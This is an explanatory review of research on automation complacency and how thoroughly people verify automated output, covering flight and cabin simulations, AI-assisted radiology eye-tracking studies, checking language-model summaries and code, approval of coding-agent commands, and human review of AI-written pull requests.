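Their argument applies to Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment with constant and varying reliability, because the researchers did not work out how often participants should have looked. The group with constant reliability, which caught fewer failures, could have checked too rarely, or the group with varying reliability could have checked too often and neglected other work.

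Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled how efficiently participants in a flight simulation divided their attention, calculated the most efficient strategy and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People using automation whose reliability was high and constant monitored less efficiently, as complacent people would. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so.

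In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This can be consistent with the break-even rule if checking takes little enough time. In the invented example, a four-second check is worth making whether the aid is wrong 2% or 1% of the time. Checking may also be worthwhile in even the most reliable condition of a simulation where automation fails repeatedly within an hour, but it may not be for equipment that fails once in several years.

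Outside such a model, the optimum is hard to calculate. The calculation requires the failure rate, the chance of noticing a failure and the value of everything else the operator could be doing, all on one scale. In the cabin simulation, nobody specified how many late carbon dioxide entries were as bad as one wrong repair. The Berlin group's standard avoids this problem because it requires operators to check only the readings that settle a diagnosis. An operator who checks fewer has not verified the diagnosis, but may have had good reason to spend the time on other tasks. A low verification score is therefore evidence of complacency relative to a prescribed procedure, which is a weaker criticism than saying the operator sampled less than the optimum.

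### A folk concept?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two researchers on accidents and human error, went further in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that complacency is a folk concept, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation. They said that definitions of complacency substitute other broad words, such as overconfidence or contentment, instead of breaking it down into measurable processes. They also thought that such concepts could not be proved wrong, which is true of complacency when the missed fault is the only evidence for it. Finally, they objected that people apply these labels to situations far from the ones in which researchers developed them.

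According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005 and classified 75% as involving "complacency and over familiarity". Aerossurance suggests this may have been a convenient label. A category that covers three-quarters of the cases gives a railway little help in deciding what to change, and the figure means little unless we know how often equally relaxed crews worked without an accident or incident.

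Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these separately from performance, use them to make predictions and test those predictions in experiments. Work on complacency meets some of these conditions. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman recorded where controllers looked as well as which conflicts they missed. Experiments could also have contradicted the idea that complacency depends on competing tasks, if people had missed just as many failures when they had only the automation to watch.

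The reply is convincing for experiments that measure looking independently of the error, but less so for accident reports, where investigators often have no record of what people looked at. It also does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because people who look less than before, or less than someone else, may still be looking as much as they should.

In 2012, Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed that accident investigators replace the label "complacency" with two more specific explanations, that a person did not perceive the risk or that they perceived it and were willing to accept it. In May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back from a site while trains were still running. The team agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. They had made the same walk earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again. One uneventful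 walk is very weak evidence about the chance of meeting a train, so they may have misjudged the risk.

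## What makes operators check more or less?

The track workers near Doncaster expected a safe walk because their last one had been safe. People also learn what to expect of an automated aid from its past performance, which experimenters can control by choosing when the aid fails. Experimenters can also change how much effort a check takes, or hold people accountable for the result. Randomly assigning people to these conditions gives better evidence of what causes them to check more or less than correlating their checking with questionnaire answers.

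### One early failure

Manzey and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of how often an aid has been right from the effect of whether it has ever been wrong. They randomly assigned 88 participants to four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses in one 30-minute block before the false diagnosis that ended the session. The other two received 20 correct diagnoses over four blocks. One group in each pair also received a false diagnosis at the start.

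Everyone had heard the usual warning that the aid could fail, so the experiment compares a warning alone with a warning and a failure.

| Diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final one | Necessary parameters opened | Followed the final false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false diagnosis | 5 | Not reported | 6 of 22 |
| False diagnosis | 5 | Not reported | 0 of 22 |
| No false diagnosis | 20 | 92.0% | 3 of 22 |
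| False diagnosis | 20 | 97.4% | 2 of 22 |

In the longer sessions, people who had seen the aid fail opened more of the necessary parameters when they checked its later, correct diagnoses. The difference was statistically significant and did not shrink over the four blocks, so one failure was enough to keep people checking more thoroughly for about two hours. In the 2008 training study with false diagnoses, people also checked more thoroughly after seeing the aid fail, so more than one experiment supports this result.

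Across all four groups, two of the 44 people who had seen a failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.049 by an exact test) and comes mostly from the short sessions, where the counts were zero and six respectively. In the long sessions they were two and three.

The figures for checking come only from the long sessions, so the experiment doesn't show that an early failure prevented errors by making people check more. In those sessions, the groups checked at different rates but made almost the same number of errors. The groups that did differ in errors have no published figures for checking. The extra checking may still have helped, since a rise of five percentage points in sampling might prevent only one or two errors among 22 people, which is too few to detect.

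Anyone who followed the early false diagnosis would soon have learned that it was wrong, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. Manzey and colleagues do not report how many people followed it. These participants met a false diagnosis before the aid had given any correct ones in the session, so that count could show whether people are more easily misled after five or 20 correct diagnoses than after none.

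### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues, reporting the same experiment in 2010, proposed that two feedback loops control how much people check. The first starts when the aid gives good advice. The person trusts it more and puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, which is likely with a reliable aid, the saved effort rewards the shorter check, and the person checks even less next time. The researchers compared this to "learned carelessness", a concept from Luedtke and Moebus.

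The other loop starts when the aid fails. Trust drops, the person checks more, and the risk of following another false diagnosis falls. The researchers expected failures to have a much stronger effect than successes, because Lee and Moray had shown that a single failure can reduce trust considerably.

To follow these changes, they asked participants between blocks to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. They hid the question among 17 others about parts of the system so that participants would not guess its purpose.

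Trust changed largely as the researchers had predicted. In the long-session group without an early failure, it rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the false diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust was still low after five correct diagnoses and recovered slowly over the next ten. It never reached the other group's level, and it dropped again after the second failure, though by less than after the first.

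Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single false one. The estimate is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after 15.

The loop that starts with failure has good support. People were randomly assigned to see an early failure or not, and those who saw one trusted the aid less and checked it more. The evidence for the other loop is incomplete. Correct diagnoses raised trust, but the checking of necessary parameters did not fall significantly over the four blocks in either group. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors either. Five people followed the final false diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and six followed it after five correct ones. Among those who had not seen an early failure, errors were less common after the longer run (three of 22 against six of 22), though a difference of that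 size could easily arise by chance.

The loop may still operate in some people even if it doesn't show up in the average. In the sleep-loss study, the people who later followed the false diagnosis during the day had checked less and less as the session went on, while the others remained careful. Two hours may also be too short for the loop to appear. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years at work, and participants who heard a warning that morning have had little time to forget it.

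The loop might also not start in a laboratory because a person has to skip part of a check before they can learn that skipping it does no harm. Someone who has just finished training and opens every necessary reading never learns this. Something else has to lead them to skip a step for the first time, and the most obvious candidate is the effort the step takes.

### Harder checks are less complete

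In the experiment with three versions of the aid, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the easiest faults, 93.1% for those of medium difficulty and 91.1% for the hardest, which also require test interventions.

These averages probably make the decline look smaller than it was. Suppose that everyone who cut a check short completed exactly half of it, either by opening one of two readings or by opening both but skipping both interventions. Then about 5% of the easy checks were incomplete (an average of 97.6%), compared with about 18% of the hardest ones (an average of 91.1%). Operators would be almost four times as likely to leave a check unfinished when the faults were hardest to tell apart.

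Because every participant worked on all three kinds of fault, differences between careful and careless people cannot explain the decline. But the hardest checks were also more complicated, and an intervention counted only if the participant performed it correctly, so some of the decline may come from people who tried an intervention and got it wrong.

Comparing versions of the aid provides a better test, because people were randomly assigned to them. On easy and medium faults, the three groups checked about equally. On the hardest faults, people with the most automated version, which also carried out the repair, completed significantly fewer steps than the other two groups. Most people in that group opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions.

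This group was probably not too busy, since it reported the largest drop in workload when the aid became available and its carbon dioxide entries improved at once. People also had not forgotten how to diagnose faults. When the researchers took the aid away in the last block, all three groups identified faults as accurately as in the first block, and faster.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that because the aid did all the hands-on work after the diagnosis, its users may have lost the habit of doing such work before the diagnosis too. The interventions may also have seemed more of a burden to people who otherwise only had to open readings and confirm.

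### When a quick decision saves time

People with the most automated version also sent the correct repair order sooner, after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other groups. All three versions gave the same diagnosis, so Manzey and colleagues infer that the first group accepted it more readily. But part of the difference may be the few seconds the other groups needed to choose the order from a menu, however well they had checked the diagnosis. The most automated version carried out the repair once the participant confirmed it.

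An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, with essentially the same task, found the opposite. Users of the most automated aid, which acted by itself unless the operator vetoed its plan, spent more time cross-checking diagnoses than users of a less automated aid.

The veto may explain the conflict. It gave the operator a fixed interval before the aid acted, so checking during that interval caused no delay. In the later experiment, the repair began as soon as the participant confirmed the diagnosis, so checking first delayed the repair. If so, how much people check depends less on the amount of automation than on how much delay checking causes. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and Manzey and colleagues note that practice effects and unequal time pressure make the earlier result hard to interpret.

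People followed the false diagnosis about equally often with all three versions, so less checking did not lead to more errors here. But skipping the interventions could have caused an error only if that diagnosis required them. In Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's experiment on military command decisions, bad advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one specific option. Their results concern the decisions people made. We would need a record of what people checked to tell whether they looked at less information or only gave the recommendation more weight.

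### Careless or efficient?

In the experiment with three versions of the aid, participants also opened fewer and fewer of the relevant parameters as they gained experience over the three blocks with the aid. Their sampling of the necessary parameters did not fall, so they were dropping only the optional ones.

Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement. The participants had learned which readings mattered and did less work, but their checks were just as conclusive. In a study that scored only relevant parameters, the same change would have counted as growing complacency.

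The dropped readings have some value as a backup. An operator who misreads the tank level may notice the mistake if the history graph does not match that reading. An operator who opens only the necessary readings can miss a false diagnosis through a single lapse of attention.

People also learn to be efficient and to be careless in much the same way. They skip a step, nothing goes wrong, and they skip it again. In the simulation, the task analysis shows whether the step was necessary. In a plant without such an analysis, an operator who skips a necessary reading sees the same result as one who skips an unnecessary reading, as long as the aid is right. The operator finds out whether the reading was necessary only when the aid is wrong.

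### Having to answer for the result

People might check more if they expect to explain their decisions to someone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with a flight simulation. Participants who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a study of software for choosing job applicants, these flight simulation participants also verified the aid's recommendations more.

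Not every study has found this effect. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. But this second result is a correlation from an analysis done after the experiment, and pilots who feel responsible may be more conscientious in general.

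In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable. Accountability seems to have prevented these extra errors in this task, but the experiment didn't measure how much the students checked.

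*Check the box!* did record checking. The researchers randomly assigned 93 participants, mostly psychology students, to different instructions. Participants then used a dashboard's ratings of ten job applicants to choose five, first for one post and then for another. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Its first page showed the ratings, but participants could see the errors only on the pages behind it. The software logged how long people spent at each level of the dashboard, how many clicks they made and which pages they visited.

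One group received only basic information. A second group also learned how the system worked and read that, because similar systems had made errors, it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

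The warning about errors increased checking, but the message about responsibility did not, although people who received it said they felt more responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for those with basic information).

Both messages told people to verify the ratings, so that instruction cannot explain the difference. The warning gave people a reason to expect errors, while the message about responsibility made an error more serious for them personally. If people weigh the chance of finding an error against the effort of checking, either message could increase checking, but responsibility has little effect on someone who expects to find nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the warning also told people more about the system and was more explicit about what to check. The responsibility message also seems to have produced only a moderate sense of responsibility, with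 an average of 3.50.

### A second person at the controls

Many workplaces put two people in charge of the same equipment, partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Having a partner might make each person check more, because people often work harder at familiar tasks when others are present. But it might also make them check less, because people tend to do less when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

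In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared one-person and two-person crews in a simulated flight. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, report when they passed certain points on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated monitor told them what to do, but failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the pairs, one student flew while the other helped to watch the displays and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

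Adding a second person made no significant difference. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

A simple calculation shows how much a second person could have helped. Suppose one person misses 31% of the unreported events, the average over all crews. If two people each watch as closely as one person alone and miss events independently, both will miss the same event about 10% of the time (31% × 31%). The pair would then miss about 0.6 of six events instead of 1.85, and if either person could stop the other, they would follow about 1.8 wrong instructions instead of 3.25.

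The pairs may have lost this advantage because each student relied on the other to watch. But the multiplication problems could also have kept the second student from looking, and some events may have been so easy to overlook that both students missed them. The second student may also have noticed a problem and not mentioned it. Skitka counted errors and did not record who looked at what, so the result does not show that sharing the task reduced anyone's checking. She recruited people to take part alone or in pairs and does not report assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

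Researchers could measure how a partner affects checking by hiding the readings behind clicks, as in the cabin simulation, and telling a random half of the participants that someone else is checking the same diagnoses. The partner would not have to exist, and any difference in sampling between the two groups would then come from the belief that someone else was checking.

The same experiment varied what people learned about the aid. One group heard that they could verify its instructions, and a second that they must. A third heard that they must verify, and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, these groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Only the third group followed significantly fewer than the others, and it missed as many of the events that the aid failed to report. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction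 on the screen had no significant effect. As in the experiment with job applicants, people responded more to information about how things go wrong than to an obligation to check.

### The aid as a partner

People may also share responsibility with the aid. In another experiment in the same report, with 80 students, Skitka asked those who had used the automated monitor whether it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to miss more events the monitor didn't report (a correlation of 0.44) and to follow more of its wrong instructions (0.66).

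These correlations are fairly strong, but people answered after the task, so someone who had left the work to the monitor could simply have been describing what they did. The feeling of shared responsibility may have led to the errors, or a lack of effort may have produced both the feeling and the errors.

The correlation between people's errors and their estimates of the monitor's reliability is even harder to interpret. The table in Skitka's report shows that people who thought the monitor failed more often made fewer errors, but the text describes the opposite relation. Even if the table is right, doubting the monitor may not have made people more careful. People who miss the monitor's failures will count fewer of them, so their errors could have led them to rate it as more reliable.

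### Stated trust and actual checking

How much people say they trust an aid may not predict how much they check it. The same students estimated, on average, that the automated monitor was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time. They also knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, either because they did not look at the better information or because they gave it too little weight.

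In the cabin simulation, people's trust gradually recovered after an early false diagnosis, but they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

Trust may still influence checking. The group that had seen the early failure trusted the aid less than the other group up to the final diagnosis, and it also checked more. The two measures diverged only over time, as trust rose in both groups but checking fell in neither. People could also start checking more because they distrust an aid, then continue out of habit after the distrust fades. Researchers would have to compare people within each group to find out whether the more trusting ones checked less, because group averages can't show this.

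Bagheri and Jamieson's 2004 study of scanning and Bailey and Scerbo's 2007 experiments with highly reliable automation also found only a weak link between stated trust and monitoring. A single trust rating may be too general to predict what someone does when a particular alarm sounds. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, the same people, using the same aid in the same session, completed nearly all of the easy checks and noticeably less of the hard ones. Their general trust in the aid is very unlikely to have changed each time the type of fault changed, so it probably does not explain the difference.

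## Does the same relation hold when people check AI output?

When AI software reads a mammogram, the radiologist can check its answer against the image, much as operators in the cabin simulation could check a diagnosis against tank levels and flow rates. Eye tracking records how much of the image the radiologist examined. If researchers know from tissue samples or later follow-up which women had cancer, they can also tell whether the radiologist caught the AI's mistakes. There is less evidence for text and code, where records more often show what people approved than what they read.

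### Marks on a mammogram

Radiologists also miss cancers when they work without a computer's help. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* explains that they may never examine the affected area, or may examine it without recognising the disease. Searching more of the image can prevent only the first kind of miss. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of eye-tracking research on lung images, reports a strong association between how much of an image people looked at and their correct detections.

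Computer-aided detection, an older technology, marks possible cancers on an image to draw attention to those a reader might overlook. A cancer that the software fails to mark corresponds to a fault that the automation misses in a control room.

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) had untrained volunteers search noisy images for faint targets. In two experiments, people looked at less of the image when software marked possible targets. In the first, people with marks did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without the software missed similar targets. In the second, the researchers found no significant increase in missed targets.

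In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue from their own studies of breast screening that such software can lead readers to miss cancers not only by reducing their search but also by changing how much evidence they require. Suppose a radiologist working alone would recall a woman for further tests because of a faint, ambiguous shadow. With the software, the radiologist waits to see whether a mark appears and doesn't recall her when none does. The radiologist has looked at the cancer in both cases, so eye tracking would show nothing wrong with the search. Some readers may even dismiss an area they had already found suspicious because the software did not mark it, although the screening procedure forbade this.

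People may also search less for reasons other than trust. Sensitive software tends to produce many false marks, and a reader who has to consider each one has less time for the rest of the image. Alberdi and colleagues had found in earlier work that the software could lead to errors even when readers said they mistrusted it. They based their account on readers' decisions and earlier research, so it lists possible causes of a miss but doesn't show how common each one is.

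### Less searching, better results

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms had cancer, and the AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but the radiologists looked longer at the cancers, for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their reading time hardly changed.

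Readers also became more accurate. The chance that a reader would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case rose from 93% to 97%. Less coverage went with better performance because the AI helped readers spend their time in the right places.

These averages cover all 150 examinations, so they cannot show what happened to cancers outside the areas the AI rated as suspicious. The researchers noted that directing people's eyes in this way may raise concerns about automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

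In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite change in coverage. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected tumours, then read them again at least two weeks later without boxes. The researchers had drawn the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the readers these figures. When a box was in the right place, the readers' gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than without boxes, and they took 4.9 seconds longer.

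Readers who know that an AI misses one tumour in five have good reason to keep searching after looking at its box. That could explain why coverage rose here and fell in the mammography study, but the studies also differed in body part, display and how they measured coverage. All three readers also saw the boxes in their first session, so practice could have made the second session quicker.

The boxes missed 12 tumours and marked nothing else on the images containing them. The table shows how each radiologist did on these images, and their coverage and reading time on images with correct boxes. The counts come from the paper's percentages.

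| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung area covered, with boxes (median) | 85.5% | 52.9% | 73.9% |
| Reading time, with boxes (median) | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Unmarked tumours read correctly, without boxes | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Unmarked tumours read correctly, with boxes | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Only radiologist 2, who searched least, was clearly misled by the missing boxes. False boxes on healthy lungs also misled radiologist 2 most. This radiologist read seven of 12 healthy images correctly without a false box but two when a false box was shown, while the others each lost one or two correct readings.

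Low coverage alone cannot explain this. Without boxes, radiologist 2 covered even less of the lungs (46.8%) but found more of these tumours than either colleague. This radiologist may have taken the absence of a box to mean there was no tumour, or stopped searching sooner when no box appeared. The gaze analysis by Matsumoto and colleagues included only images with correct boxes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. With three readers, the match between low coverage and errors could also be a coincidence.

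### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports both gaze and accuracy for cases the AI got wrong. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with AI six weeks later. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something as suspicious in 14 healthy ones.

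Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader recognised 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, readers also looked around slightly less in these cases, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

Both changes are in the direction expected if less looking led to more misses, but a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. But the rate does not measure where people looked, so a reader could fixate at nearly the usual rate and still skip the one area that mattered.

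The healthy cases suggest another explanation. Readers correctly cleared 39% of them with AI and 21% without it, even though the AI had wrongly marked every one. If they had followed the marks, they would have cleared fewer. With AI, they recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, which fits Alberdi and colleagues' description of readers starting to demand stronger evidence before they recall someone. The AI displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score may have reassured readers.

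The AI session always came second, so something else may have changed over the six weeks. The researchers also chose an unusually large share of cases that the AI got wrong, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to everyday screening. The drop in detection is still large for such experienced readers, and the small change in gaze explains little of it.

### Going back to the image

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest counterpart to the cabin simulation's click log. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 images with a recommendation from a supposed AI. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and participants were not told how often the AI would make mistakes.

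Half of the participants could open a card that told them which part of the image to inspect and what to look for. The card gave no further diagnosis. The software also recorded whether people zoomed in on the image or inspected part of it closely.

Han and colleagues report percentages from which we can calculate how often people rejected wrong advice with and without such a check. Each group saw about 168 wrong recommendations in total.

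| | No card available | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected after a recorded check | 29 of 48 (60%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| Rejected without a recorded check | 57 of 120 (48%) | 53 of 105 (50%) |

People caught wrong advice more often when they had checked it, by about 13 points in one group and 16 in the other. The relation is in the same direction as in most of the Berlin experiments, but weaker than in the daytime session of the sleep-loss experiment, where everyone who caught the false diagnosis had made a complete check.

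One reason is that people without a recorded check had still seen the X-ray, which, unlike the readings in the cabin simulation, was on the screen throughout and could be judged without zooming in. The question also had only two possible answers, so someone who ignored both the image and the advice would reject half of the wrong recommendations by guessing.

As in the Berlin experiments, people may have checked because they already doubted the AI's output, which would make checking look more useful than it is. But people may also zoom in most on difficult images, where they are more likely to err, which would make checking look less useful. Each person contributed several trials, so the counts contain less independent information than the same number of trials from different people would.

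Comparing the two groups avoids the problem of who chose to check, if the groups were alike to begin with. When the advice was wrong, people with the card moved their eyes between the advice and the image 8.52 times, compared with 6.04 for people without it. They also looked at the image for longer (5.12 seconds compared with 4.26), but rejected only slightly more of the wrong advice (56.5% compared with 51.2%).

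Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as an improvement in diagnosis. Even if every trial were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about five points worse to 16 points better. The card was clearly associated with more looking, but the experiment does not establish whether the additional looking helped.

People may also look back and forth between the advice and the image because they are confused about which is right. In that case, eye movements will increase without any gain in accuracy.

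### Doctors who had already looked

In another experiment, doctors stopped most of the AI's dangerous advice without going back to the patient's data. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse, a paper chart and a monitor. Each saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of two treatments. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, which were unsafe for two of the six patients.

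The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. The 19 doctors with eye-tracking data looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the chart or the monitor.

The doctors had examined the patient and chosen their own doses before seeing any output from the AI, so they could compare its recommendation with their own. A measure that starts when the advice appears would leave out this earlier work, and they would seem to have barely checked the advice. The unsafe doses were also extreme, so the doctors may have recognised many of them from general knowledge.

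*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze data in more detail and found no strong evidence that the number of fixations was related to how far a doctor's final dose moved towards the AI's. The AI also displayed four kinds of explanation, such as which patient data had most influenced its advice. Doctors did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe, and they did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful. With 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

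The medical studies differ in what they recorded and in how well it predicted the detection of wrong advice.

| Study | Change or difference in looking | Result when the AI was wrong | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, first experiment | Less of the image covered with marks | More unmarked targets missed | Present |
| Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, second experiment | Less of the image covered with marks | No significant change | Absent |
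| Taib and colleagues | Slightly fewer fixations per second with AI | Far more cancers missed | Same direction, but very different sizes |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | One reader covered much less than the others | That reader made the most errors | Present, but only three readers |
| Han and colleagues, trials with and without a check | Zoomed in, inspected closely or opened the card | More wrong advice rejected | Present |
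| Han and colleagues, groups with and without the card | More looking with the card | Slightly more wrong advice rejected | Uncertain |
| Festor and colleagues | No additional looking at patient data | Most unsafe advice stopped | Absent after the advice appeared |

### What would a complete check be?

The Berlin group could calculate a verification score because they could list the readings that settled each diagnosis. Nobody has such a list for a mammogram. To detect a cancer the AI missed, a radiologist has to look at the area where the cancer is, without knowing that location in advance. In a healthy breast, no single area is enough to show that the AI didn't miss a cancer.

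The share of the image covered is a poor substitute for a verification score. The radiologists in the study by Gommers and colleagues covered only 11.1% of the breast area without AI, but detected 81.7% of the cancers. Experienced readers can use peripheral vision to decide where to look closely, so the radiologists were not neglecting the other 88.9%. Coverage of 11% is therefore not equivalent to a verification score of 0.11. It also can't be compared with the 47% to 86% in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, who counted covered areas differently.

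Checking text raises further problems. Suppose a language model summarises ten reports of 40 pages each and cites one of them after every sentence. The raw data are 400 pages long, and the user probably wanted a summary because they had no time to read them. If the model has misreported one of the ten, a user who opens three at random has a 30% chance of opening that one. They still have to find the passage and notice that it doesn't support the sentence. The citations also won't lead the user to an important finding that the model has left out.

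Software could record which sources a user opens, much as the click on a tank level was recorded, but this would not show whether the user read the passage that mattered. To test whether users who open sources catch more errors, researchers would also need to give them answers with known errors and record which ones each user caught.

The missing standard is even harder to supply for computer code. A change to one line may be correct by itself but break another part of the program that relies on the old behaviour. The file that would reveal the problem is then not among the changes the reviewer receives, so the reviewer could read every changed line, for an apparent score of 100%, without seeing the evidence.

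Unlike the aid in the cabin simulation, a language model can also give reasons for its answer, and a user may read those instead of the raw data. If the explanation makes sense, the user may feel that they have checked the answer. But the explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so it may repeat the same mistake. In a record of time spent, ten minutes of reading the explanation could look like careful checking, even if the user never opened the raw data.

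Fluent and confident language may make automation bias worse, but it is uncertain how much this matters in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the idea as plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions. A programming agent, for example, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and it may ask for permission before each step. The user can read the command before approving it, or tell the agent to stop asking.

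Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without asking for any approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The figure was over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

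Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interrupting is also the main way to stop an agent that doesn't ask for permission. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption doesn't always mean that someone has noticed an error. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

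These figures measure the amount of oversight, but not how many errors people caught or let through. A user who approves everything automatically may read the finished code carefully, while another may approve each command individually without reading it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a detection rate. It also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of requests were harmless, so this figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

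Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more earlier requests they refused only about 5%. This drop is consistent with people learning to stop reading after a long series of harmless requests. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

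The experiment did not measure what the testers read, so it is unclear how many looked at the command but did not recognise the danger. They were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so some may have seen the danger and not cared. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these requests with its own automated check, and therefore has an interest in showing that human review works badly. The detection rate is still strikingly low, but the experiment does not show whether reading more of the commands would have raised it.

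### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request so that colleagues can review it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studies a company where AI came to write about 90% of these changes. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level and reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

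The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If both comparisons start from about the same period, then for every 100 changes the company used to handle, people reviewed 89 and did not review 11. It now handles 310, of which people review about 211 and do not review about 99. People therefore review more than twice as many changes as before, but the number they do not review has grown ninefold. The share of pull requests with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%, and these reviews partly replaced human ones.

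When people did review AI-written changes, they did not seem to rush. After adjusting for author, month and size of the change, the researchers found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on others. The time from the first human review to acceptance was about 20% longer. More comments may mean reviewers were more careful or the code had more problems, and some of the extra time may have been spent waiting.

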